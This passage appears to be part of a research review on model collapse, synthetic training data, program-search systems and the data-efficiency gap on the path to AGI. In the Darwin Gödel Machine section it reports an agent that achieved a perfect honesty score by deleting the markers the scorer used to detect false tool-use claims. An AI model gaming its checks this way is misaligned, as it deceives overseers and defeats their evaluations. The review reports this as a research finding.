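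Statisticians often divide by M − 1 instead, which corrects the bias in each step. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance in each chain still shrinks towards zero, even though the expected variance stays the same. This is possible because the changes multiply. If the variance rises by half in one generation and falls by half in the next, 75% of it remains. A few chains with very high variance keep the average up while most of the others shrink. With M = 100, a typical chain has about 36% of its original variance after 100 generations.

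Rare words disappear in a similar way. Suppose a word occurs once in a million-word text, and someone creates another text of the same length by drawing words at random with the same frequencies. The word has a 37% chance of not appearing in the new text. Once it is missing it cannot return, because each text depends only on the one before. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, the word has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, while a word that occurred 100 times is almost certain to survive. They conclude that collapse takes a long time when samples are large, at least in simple cases like these. But rare facts are also the hardest for models to learn, so even a slow loss would affect the facts on which models are already weakest.

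### Language models trained on their own output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then gave it each 64-token passage from those articles and had it write the next 64 tokens. They fine-tuned the next model in the same way on these outputs, which together contained as much text as the original articles.

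In one version of the experiment, later models received none of the original articles. In another, the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation. The models became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text in both versions, but only slightly in the version that kept the 10%.

Given a test passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture. By the ninth generation, the continuation was about jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models lost variety, producing more of the text to which the first model assigned the highest probability, but they also accumulated errors, producing some text that the first model would never have written.

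The average decline was smaller than the jackrabbit example suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in an earlier version of the same study, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

### Keeping the old data

Shumailov and colleagues' main experiment replaced the training text at every generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old text with adding to it. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, then had each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error rose over the generations at every model size they tried, from 9 million to 125 million parameters. When they kept all the earlier stories, error stayed level or fell.

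Models had written the original stories too, so the experiment shows the value of keeping old data, whether or not people wrote it.

A simpler case, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to data from the previous one, helps explain the difference. Every generation introduces some random error. If new data replace the old, each generation adds the same amount, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only a tenth of the total by the tenth generation. It therefore shifts the fitted line about a tenth as far, which adds a hundredth as much squared error. The total stays below a fixed limit:

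1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered discarding the old data but generating a larger batch each time, so that every model gets as much data as it would if the data accumulated. The table gives the error in each case, with the first model's error set to 1.

| Training data | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
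| Latest batch only, always the same size | 10 | 100 | None |
| Latest batch only, growing each time | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| All batches so far | at most 1.55 | at most 1.63 | at most 1.64 |

More data slows the growth in error, but only keeping the earlier data stops it from growing without limit. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), many studies have found that keeping the original data limits the error. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy, adding fresh real data at each generation.

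A model can still get worse when there is a limit on its error. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the old data in an experiment with pictures of faces, error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

### Which case describes the web

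Schaeffer and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, argue that the replacement experiments are unrealistic because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They also found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which helps explain why researchers disagree. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while another said the model avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

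They forecast that average performance will not fall catastrophically, but that models will lose some rare material. They do not know how much or how fast.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives a more pessimistic result, showing that even when synthetic data make up only 1% of a training set, adding more data can stop improving the model. This does not contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, since an error can stay below a limit without continuing to fall. But the proof is for a simplified statistical task, and it may not apply to every kind of generated text.

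The kind of generated text seems to matter. In large-scale tests with a single round of training on generated text, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that mixing in rephrased natural text could help a model substantially. Mixing in textbook-style passages that a model had composed itself often made performance worse, even when most of the mixture was natural text. This may be because a rephrased article still contains the information its human author put there.

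The web is also more complicated than a single chain of models. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) describes a network in which thousands of models train on shared collections and add their output to them. It cites a projection that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or modified. That figure could include pages that people wrote themselves, using a model only to correct the grammar, so it is a poor measure of how much human information is disappearing. Differences between models may slow the loss, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025).

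People also choose what to publish. A programmer who posts a model's code only after checking that it runs has removed many of the failures. The model output that reaches the web is therefore a selected sample, whereas most of these experiments train on a random one.

### Choosing what the next generation learns from

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of selection by training a small transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. The model's first answer was accurate to within 1% only 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was that accurate 60.4% of the time. But choosing the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability gave an accurate answer only 19.2% of the time, so the model often produced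 a good answer that its own probabilities didn't identify.

They then trained new models on the first model's answers. Even with 10 million unchecked answers, fifty times the original number of examples, a new model did worse than the first. When a perfect checker removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

The checker does not have to be perfect. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong, k the chance that the checker keeps a correct answer, and w the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones in the selected data if:

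(1 − p) × k > p × w, which is the same as p < 1 / (1 + w/k)

Without selection, k and w are equal, so more than half of the original answers have to be correct. If the checker keeps every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones, up to 80% of the original answers can be wrong. For a simplified classification task with unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that the next model becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong answers is below this threshold and completely inaccurate if it is above. Real tasks do not have such a sharp boundary, but the same ratio was a good guide to performance in their experiments.

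Finding a good checker is harder when there is no definite right answer. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 to summarise news articles and used its summaries to train further models. Selecting the summaries most similar to ones written by people worked best. Selecting with Llama 3, a better summariser, worked no better than choosing at random. Selecting by Llama 2's own preferences worked better, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy to learn from. The researchers had also supplied articles that were not in the first model's training data, so the further models were not learning from nothing.

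Selection can also preserve the structure of language. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) treated collapse as a version of iterated learning, which Kirby and colleagues studied in people. They had language models write 50,000 passages in each of ten generations. For each generation they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model, so only the text passed from one generation to the next.

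Rare sentence types and rare irregular verbs disappeared first. By the third generation, for example, "wrung" had become "wringed". The researchers also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, with 1 as perfect consistency. Without selection, the score for Llama 2 rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of the passages made little difference, with a final score of 0.33, but keeping the 70% that a larger model rated most informative, coherent and easy to summarise gave a final score of 0.48.

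This shows that selection can prevent a loss, but not that the models' language became better for communication. Human-written English scored only 0.43, so a higher score may just mean that the sentences were more uniform. The larger model that chose the passages had also learned from an enormous amount of human text. But selection may not always be necessary to keep some structure. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that generations of simplified networks can settle on a structured set of data instead of getting steadily worse.

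### From preservation to improvement

Under Mesoudi and Thornton's proposed definition, cumulative culture requires variation, social transmission, improvement and repetition. Models that train on each other's unfiltered output have variation, transmission and repetition, but nothing in the process favours improvement.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a text to one language model, passed that model's version to the next, and continued down the chain. Biases too small to notice in one reply could build up over many, and the texts drifted towards "attractors", properties that chains tend to approach wherever they start. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. The chain passed on text without selecting the better versions, so the experiment tested distortion, not whether later stories improved.

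Chains of models can develop useful structure in an invented language. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), pairs of language models communicated in artificial words, and later generations learned part of the vocabulary of earlier ones. In one of the languages, words for two objects ended in *-pepi* and words for three in *-pitite*. But "ginupepi" meant two objects of a particular shape in any of three colours, so a listener could not tell the colour. A language can become more regular while its words become less precise, as in Kirby's experiments with people.

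In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) added selection. Their agents played a game, each starting with 10 units of a resource. In every round, a donor could give some of its units to a partner, who received twice that amount. Everyone gains if all the agents are generous, but each can gain more by receiving without giving. The half that finished with the most resources survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors.

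Over ten generations under the same arrangement, cooperation and payoffs increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did not reliably increase among those based on Gemini 1.5. Cooperation fell among agents based on GPT-4o.

Selection may not have caused the improvement. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) explains that the new agents might have tended to change the strategies in one direction. If Claude tends to make any strategy a little more generous, cooperation could increase regardless of which agents survived. The market experiment therefore includes a neutral condition without selection. It also hides the market's rules from the agents so that they cannot plan around the rules. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents the rules, including that the best-performing half would survive, so the agents could reason about how to succeed. Their experiment also had no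 comparison with a single agent given the same amount of computation to improve its strategy.

### When generations beat a single learner

Ten generations take about ten times as much computation as one, and a single learner given ten times as long might do just as well. Unless an experiment also tests such a learner, it is hard to know whether culture has contributed anything. The pigeon experiment avoided this problem by also testing lone birds.

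Cook (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, made a similar comparison with reinforcement learning agents. These were small networks, not language models, and they learned simple tasks such as finding goals in the right order. New agents could observe an agent from the previous generation, but they also had to explore for themselves. They outperformed agents trained for a single lifetime with the same total experience.

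Each generation passed on behaviour that new agents could watch. In one version, an agent used what it saw within a session, through in-context learning. In the other, training stored the behaviour in the agent's parameters. The task's reward determined which behaviour was worth learning, so neither the agents nor the researchers had to judge each attempt.

The important condition was a balance between social and independent learning. An agent that only copies can at best match the one before it, but without any copying each agent has to start again. Mesoudi and Thornton describe a related problem in human groups, where inventing something new takes more effort than copying it, so people may stop inventing if others take all the benefit. Developers can avoid this by setting how much each agent copies, though they have to find the right balance.

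### Program search with an automatic scorer

The clearest additions to human knowledge from this kind of process come from systems that write programs and test them. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, which uses a language model to search for programs that solve mathematical problems. The researchers first write a program that scores solutions. FunSearch then repeats these steps:

1. Choose two earlier programs, favouring those with high scores.
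2. Put both in the model's input and ask for a better version.
3. Run the new program and discard it if it fails or produces an invalid solution.
4. Otherwise, store the program with its score so that the model can build on it later.

FunSearch keeps its programs in separate groups, called islands, so that one early success does not take over the search. Periodically, it empties the weaker half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from one of the stronger islands.

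One of FunSearch's successes was on the cap set problem. The task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, without any three forming a line. Lines can wrap around the edges of the grid. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. Anyone can check that no three of those points form a line.

In 2025 Google DeepMind followed FunSearch with AlphaEvolve, which can modify much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 discovery. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

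AlphaEvolve's developers also tested a version that returned to the starting program each time instead of building on earlier results. It did worse on matrix multiplication and on a geometrical problem, even as the computing budget grew. This is good evidence that accumulation improved the search, but a single model that kept good notes on its own attempts might do as well. One could even describe AlphaEvolve that way, because its population of programs evolves during the search while the language models that modify them stay the same.

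Agents can also pass on skills. Voyager, a 2023 system based on GPT-4, explored Minecraft and built a library of programs for tasks such as making tools. When its developers gave the library to a different agent, that agent completed some new tasks that it had previously failed. However, the skills were passed on only once, not over many generations.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), agents passed on their own code. Each agent was a program that used a language model to write software, and it could produce a new agent by modifying its own code. The researchers tested every new agent on programming tasks and kept an archive of working ones, including some that were not the best so far. Over 80 rounds, the success rate on one set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. A version that built only on the latest agent did worse, which suggests that a mediocre agent can be a useful step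 towards a better one.

The same project showed that selection can improve an agent's score without making the agent more honest. In one experiment, the researchers scored agents on whether they avoided falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims.

### Refining a skill and opening up new ones

Both these systems and pigeons meet Mesoudi and Thornton's four conditions. Mesoudi and Thornton suspect that human success depends on further features of culture. Inventions build on earlier ones, branch into different designs and combine again. People also find new uses for them, as when shipbuilders adapted the iron hinges of cathedral doors for rudders. An invention can also create new goals, as cars created the need for better car tyres.

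*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* similarly distinguishes improving tools that exploit a known set of natural phenomena from learning to exploit new ones. A bowmaker might improve a bow by changing its shape, but refining it would never turn it into a gun, which relies on an explosion instead of bent wood. The paper argues that the extraordinary diversity of human culture comes from exploiting more phenomena.

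Program search has some of these further features. FunSearch can combine ideas from two programs, and its islands let different approaches develop separately. But the scorer is fixed, much as the pigeons' destination was, so each search improves performance on a goal someone has already chosen.

AlphaEvolve has come closer to changing the conditions of its own development. Google used it to speed up part of the software that trains its Gemini models, which reduced training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini models helped in a small way to train their successors. But people chose the task, decided how to measure success and put the result to use.

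### What separates loss from accumulation

Keeping earlier work protects against loss. Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept every batch of text, and the program search systems keep archives. Improvement also requires new variants and a way to select the better ones. Selecting by the model's own confidence failed on the eigenvalues, and selecting at random failed to preserve the structure of Guo and colleagues' texts.

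The strongest results use a check that does not depend on a model's opinion, such as running a program or counting points. None of these populations has shown sustained improvement without an outside check of this kind. The evidence so far therefore supports premise 5 if "by itself" excludes every outside check, although people rely on such checks too.

If checks are allowed, the premise is false in at least some areas, because FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have produced results that were not in the record. People still choose the problems and design the scorers, and they wrote most of the text that the models learned from. But their work does not grow with every attempt, since one scoring program can test millions of candidates.

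Medicine, law and most practical crafts have no quick and reliable way to score results. Human culture has still accumulated knowledge in such areas, where feedback is slow and hard to interpret. One example is the Tukanoans' method of preparing manioc. Populations of models have not yet been shown to accumulate knowledge of this kind.

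## What the gap implies for the path to AGI

Premise 6 is that the way models learn determines the path to AGI. People who agree that the data gap is large draw four different conclusions from it. Some think the gap hardly matters, because developers can spread the cost of training over a huge number of uses. Some think it limits what models can do. Others expect someone to discover a much better learning algorithm, and still others expect known methods to close the gap by using more computation.

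### Spreading the cost over many uses

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for this training, because the person would be near retirement by the time they finished and could then work on only one project at a time. But an AI developer can train a model on all that code and then run as many copies as customers will pay for.

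The argument assumes that a developer can collect enough examples of a task, and that the task comes up often enough to repay the cost:

cost per use = training cost / number of uses + running cost per use

Patel's example is turning old documents into polished Word files. The prices here are invented. A developer pays 500 experts $100 an hour for 200 hours each and spends the same amount on computation and staff, for a total of $20 million. Running the model then costs 10 cents per document. A person paid $50 an hour learns the job in 100 hours, then spends half an hour on each of 5,000 documents. That comes to $26 per document, including $1 for training.

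The model needed 1,000 times as many hours of instruction as the person. The table shows how much this matters for common and rare tasks, and what would change if the model needed less instruction and its training cost fell in proportion.

| Documents before the task changes | Person | Model, 100,000 expert hours | Model, 1,000 expert hours | Model, 100 expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $26 | $0.12 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
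| 1 million | $26 | $20.10 | $0.30 | $0.12 |
| 100,000 | $26 | $200 | $2.10 | $0.30 |
| 1,000 | $30 | $20,000 | $200 | $20.10 |

Better data efficiency saves only two cents per document on the most common task. On the rarest task, a model is cheaper than a person only if it can learn from as little instruction as the person does. At the original training cost, the developer has to process about 770,000 documents before the model is cheaper than the person, and has to start again if the task changes.

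In his LessWrong essay on the data gap, Samuel Knoche reaches a similar conclusion. Even if models remain 100 times less data-efficient than people, he expects them to automate many jobs quickly. People would keep an advantage where automation costs more than their wages and the work changes faster than developers can retrain a model.

Competition could make it harder to recover the training cost. Patel cites Epoch AI's estimate that openly released models are four months behind the best closed ones. He thinks competitors can catch up quickly because they can train on a leading model's answers. If so, a developer that pays for expert data may have only a few months before others offer the same skill.

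### The market for expert data

Patel says the industry that supplies this data earns billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions. Companies such as Mercor and Surge recruit lawyers to write realistic securities filings and management consultants to write market research. According to Forethought, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Scale AI, another supplier, has moved from crowdsourced workers towards qualified experts. The start-up Mechanize turns real software into practice tasks for models.

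This spending suggests that developers think adding common tasks to the training data is profitable. Customers seem to find the resulting models worth paying for. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, though revenue does not show whether the training made a profit.

This spending also fits Patel's claim that models learn new skills inefficiently. But the spending could be growing because developers are covering more skills or demanding more reliable work, even if each skill takes less data than before. A better measure would be the number of expert hours needed to bring a new model up to a fixed standard on one skill, tracked from year to year. Developers rarely publish such figures.

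### The supply of text

If developers can make up for inefficient learning only with more data, progress could slow when the data run out. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that people have written the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text (90% confidence interval: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), excluding low-quality text and allowing for training on the same text more than once. They gave an 80% chance that developers would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

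The date when the text runs out depends on how much of it developers use to train each model. If they use five times the compute-optimal amount, to make the model cheaper to run, the text lasts until 2027. At 100 times the optimal amount, it would have run out in 2025.

A simple extrapolation gives a similar date. Training sets grew thirtyfold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Llama 3 in 2024. The estimated stock is 20 times Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, so developers would reach it in late 2027 at the same rate. The largest training set Knoche lists for an openly released model is 40 trillion tokens, for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Patel's estimate for the leading models, tens to hundreds of trillions, is too broad to show whether any developer has reached the limit.

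The same group's earlier forecast is a reason for caution. In 2022 they predicted that developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. The discovery that models can learn from several passes through the same text raised it by another factor of two to five.

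Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes this. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that text, images, audio and video would together provide the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, predicts that this material and model-written text will be enough for continued growth.

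Running out of new text also wouldn't stop progress immediately. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that training larger models on the same text could bring further gains, up to the equivalent of about 100 times more computation. Forethought thinks that limited text was already slowing progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning and other new methods made up for it.

Yann LeCun objects to the kind of data used to train language models rather than the amount. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his view that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because a system also has to understand the physical world. Developers have partly accepted this, and now also train models on images and on tasks where the model acts and gets a result. His claim may well be true of text alone, but it no longer applies to the leading models, because they learn from more than text.

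### Tasks with too little data

Yarrow Bouchard argues in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) that even an enormous stock of public text may contain little about a particular job. Psychotherapists rarely release recordings of their sessions, because of patients' privacy. Business negotiations take place in private, and there may be no video of a factory worker using an obscure machine. If models need thousands of times as much data as people, they will never get enough to learn work like this.

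Bouchard bases the figure of thousands on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. The program first imitated human games and then, by Bouchard's account, played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard allows a professional player a generous 23 years of practice, which makes the person more than 2,500 times as efficient. Knoche calculates only about 13,300 years of play from AlphaStar's published training details, which would lower the ratio to about 580. Both ratios compare a person who already understood armies, maps and buildings with a program that started with no knowledge.

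Data on tasks like these are missing partly because nobody has paid to collect them. Forethought suggests having 1,000 people in each occupation record their screens and wear cameras. Within four months, each group would produce more than 300 years of experience. That would not be enough for a model that needed thousands of working lifetimes, so the plan also relies on better learning methods. Employers would also have to hand over information that gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought suggests that each employer could have a private version of the model trained on its own data.

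### Learning on the job

Patel has also argued that models cannot replace many employees until they can keep learning from their work, an ability researchers call continual learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the argument at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025).

Patel compares using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom has to leave after making a mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. However good the notes become, no student will learn the instrument from them. Similarly, when Patel wrote essays with a model, its suggestions improved after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

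Mowshowitz thinks users can solve much of this problem with existing tools. Patel could save his corrections and include them in the input for every new session. A programmer who doesn't want a model to undo an improvement could explain the improvement in a code comment. Mowshowitz also points out that companies spend years training some employees, but few have put comparable effort into training a model for one job.

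The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that learning on the job is useful, but thinks reinforcement learning could work much as it does in people. An employee, for example, notices that a meeting went badly, works out why and behaves differently next time. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt regards these as differences of degree that are already shrinking.

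Saved notes are probably enough for preferences, such as how Patel likes his paragraphs. They are less likely to be enough for a skill that takes months to develop, since evidence on fine-tuning suggests models still have trouble storing new abilities without damaging old ones. Patel's argument therefore still explains well why models fall short in some jobs, but it doesn't show that the problem is permanent.

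### Whether AI research could remove the limit

Forethought's main objection to a data limit is that automated researchers could find a better way of learning. It expects models to become good enough at AI research to improve their own methods inside a data centre, and eventually to design an algorithm that learns a job from as little experience as a person needs.

Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained models do, so an algorithm developed on computer tasks could also work in a hospital or a factory. For example, AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess cannot play Go.

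Forethought accepts that data would slow this process down. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. A model that invented a replacement would have only its own few papers to train on, so it might be worse at using the new design than the old one. Models would also have no human experts left to learn from once they surpassed them. Forethought expects these problems to slow the process by less than a factor of two.

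That estimate applies only after models match human AI researchers, and Forethought says a lack of data might significantly delay that. Models have plenty of finished code to learn from, but far fewer examples of researchers deciding which experiments are worth running.

The plan relies on inefficient learners to discover efficient learning, but that isn't necessarily circular. FunSearch made discoveries with a model that usually failed, because a program could check every attempt. Researchers can similarly check an idea about data efficiency by training a small model on a fixed amount of text and measuring its error. But each check takes a whole training run, so millions of attempts would take much more compute than in FunSearch. An improvement can also disappear at a larger scale, as the benefit of training on cellular automata did.

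### A learning algorithm nobody has found

Steven Byrnes thinks that the missing algorithm exists in the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a fairly uniform learning system that starts out random. Its design has to fit in a small genome, yet people with that design invented farming, science and rockets. People can also learn a new job without anyone redesigning their brains. Byrnes expects an AI with a similar algorithm to do the same, which would make most of the expert-data industry unnecessary.

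An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could also learn much more. A person has time to take in only a few hundred million words, but a developer could train the AI on the whole cultural record. Patel adds that a model able to learn on the job could combine the experience of all its copies. If 1,000 copies worked in different offices for a week and shared everything they learned, each would have about 19 years of experience. Patel thinks this could cause an intelligence explosion even without further improvement in algorithms.

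Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist even though companies have spent billions of dollars on AI research without finding it, because simple ideas can take a long time to find. For example, people had suitcases and wheels long before they put wheels on suitcases.

A harder objection to answer is that the brain's example proves less than Byrnes needs. It shows that data-efficient learning is possible, but not that the method is simple or that it would need little computation on an ordinary computer. The genome limits the length of the brain's design, but a short program can take an enormous amount of computation to run. Knoche also doubts that copying the brain's way of adjusting synapses would help much, because that method evolved for slow, noisy cells, and computer chips don't have those constraints.

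Bouchard agrees that current methods lack something fundamental but concludes that AGI is far away. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six missing abilities, including data efficiency, continual learning and learning from video. Nobody can predict when researchers will solve them, so Bouchard sees no reason to expect AGI soon or to expect the solutions to arrive suddenly.

Byrnes and Bouchard disagree less about when AGI will arrive than about how much warning there would be. Bouchard gives it less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by 2032. Byrnes guesses that it will probably take 5 to 25 years, and most of that range falls after 2032. But Byrnes thinks that once the new approach does anything impressive, researchers may need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, an AI much better and faster than people at almost everything. Bouchard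 thinks we have no particular reason to expect a discovery without warning. The history of unsolved problems does not settle this, since some were solved through decades of visible progress and others by a single idea.

### Known methods and more computation

Knoche thinks no such discovery is needed. He argues that model size and people's prior knowledge account for part of the gap, and that developers could close most of the rest mainly by combining existing methods.

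His most important example is a learned world model, a simulation like the one in which Dreamer 4 practised. Knoche cites EfficientZero V2, which learned 26 Atari video games from about two hours of play each and beat the human reference score on average. It used extra computation to plan and to re-examine its earlier play. But people beat every program in the comparison on 9 of the games, mostly ones that require long exploration with few rewards.

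Atari games are much simpler than an office, and Knoche acknowledges that nobody has built a comparable simulation for everything a language model does. His list also does not show that the causes explain the whole gap. But it has some experimental support, because several of the methods have reduced the amount of data needed.

*Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, a proposal on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, falls between Knoche's view and Byrnes's. It suggests training very large networks with unusually big adjustments to their parameters at each step, to push them away from memorising their data and towards a more general solution, saving data and computation. According to the proposal, such a network would perform poorly until near the end of its training. If so, developers might mistake a successful run for a failure, and the improvement could come with little warning.

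### Sudden progress and the regulation of computation

Byrnes expects a data-efficient learner to need far less computation for training than today's leading models. Knoche expects it to need more.

The difference matters for the speed of progress. Byrnes thinks the world already has far more computing power than the new algorithm would require, so its discoverers could train it quickly and run a huge number of copies on existing chips. In Knoche's view, progress would depend on expensive hardware and would probably be uneven. He thinks models might write code better than any person well before they have a lasting memory of their work. Governments and companies would then see strong but incomplete systems first and have some time to respond.

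It also matters for regulation, because some proposals for controlling AI rely on only a few companies owning enough chips to train a leading model. A government could require those companies to report large training runs or test the results. Knoche thinks the data gap is no reason to expect this approach to become irrelevant. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could eventually train a superintelligence, so knowing where the large data centres are would help only slightly. He also thinks governments are very unlikely to be able to regulate researchers who experiment with small models and publish their code.

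Knoche is less confident that running a trained model will require much computation, so someone who obtained a copy of an AGI might be able to run it on ordinary hardware even if they could never have trained it. Researchers also tend to reduce the computation a method needs after they discover it. If the first data-efficient learner needs a large data centre, controls on computation could provide some time, but perhaps not much.

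### Task horizons

One way to test whether inefficient learning is already stopping progress is to measure whether models can complete longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

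This is evidence against an immediate limit. In 2025 Patel expected longer computer tasks to slow progress, because a model might have to work for two hours before a developer could tell whether it had succeeded. METR's tasks are mainly in software, where programs can check much of the work, so he may still be right about email, invoices and taxes.

The horizon also does not measure data efficiency. Suppose a model trained on 10,000 software projects can complete a day-long project. It may have learned more from each project than earlier models did, or it may simply have had more projects to learn from. METR's results would be the same either way. A model that succeeds half the time may also be far from reliable enough to work alone.

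### Whether data efficiency has improved

Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and Forethought is unsure. Leading developers change their data, model size and methods together, which makes it hard to isolate how efficiently a model learns.

Experiments with a fixed amount of text give clearer results. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens of web text. They used small training runs to predict the best settings for larger ones, and how to divide computation between the size and number of models in an ensemble. Their method reduced the loss by more than 0.15 compared with earlier recipes, which means 14% lower perplexity. The error kept falling as they added computation, unlike with some earlier recipes. The settings predicted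 from the small runs worked in runs with up to 12 times as much computation.

The result continues the progress Kim and colleagues made in 2025 by ensembling models. It supports Knoche's view that developers can use computation to get more from the same text. But the improvement is in predicting web pages, and may not carry over equally to reasoning or learning a job. Byrnes's view could also still be right, since an undiscovered algorithm could save both data and computation.

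Trained models have also become better at learning within a session, as their progress on ARC-AGI-3 suggests, but to learn on the job they must keep what they learn.

### Forecasts so far

It is too early to judge most of the forecasts that would distinguish between these positions. The table includes some that people have stated clearly enough to check.

| Forecast | Made in | Position in October 2026 |
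|---|---|---|
| Developers will have used all high-quality text by 2024 (the group behind Villalobos and colleagues) | 2022 | The group withdrew it in 2024 |
| An AI will be able to do a person's taxes from start to finish by the end of 2026 (two Anthropic researchers) | 2025 | Not yet due |
| Even odds of an AI doing a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager by 2028 (Patel) | 2025 | Not yet due |
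| Even odds of an AI learning on the job as well as a person by 2032 (Patel), or by the end of 2028 (the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo) | 2025 | Not yet due |
| The valuations of AI companies will have to crash (Bouchard) | 2025, with no deadline | No crash so far |
| Demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026 (Patel) | 2026 | Not yet due |

Patel and Kokotajlo disagree about learning on the job mainly because Kokotajlo expects AI to speed up AI research first. He thinks progress will accelerate once models write code better than people, so an advance that would normally take until 2032 could come several years sooner.

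Investors have so far done the opposite of what Bouchard forecast. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. But a valuation reflects what investors expect, and they could be wrong.

Bouchard also claimed in November 2025 that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field. FunSearch's record-setting result on the cap set problem was already a counterexample, unless one gives all the credit to the program that scored its attempts. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to two open Erdős problems make the claim harder to defend. But they do not refute Bouchard's wider point about jobs with little data, because mathematics has an unusually large written record and reliable ways to check an answer.

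Byrnes's view is the hardest to test in advance. He predicts that language models will never be able to start a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. A model that did this would prove him wrong, but continued failure would also fit Bouchard's view, or could mean that developers need more time. Because Byrnes expects the new algorithm to look unimportant until shortly before it becomes powerful, the absence of an impressive prototype is only weak evidence against him.
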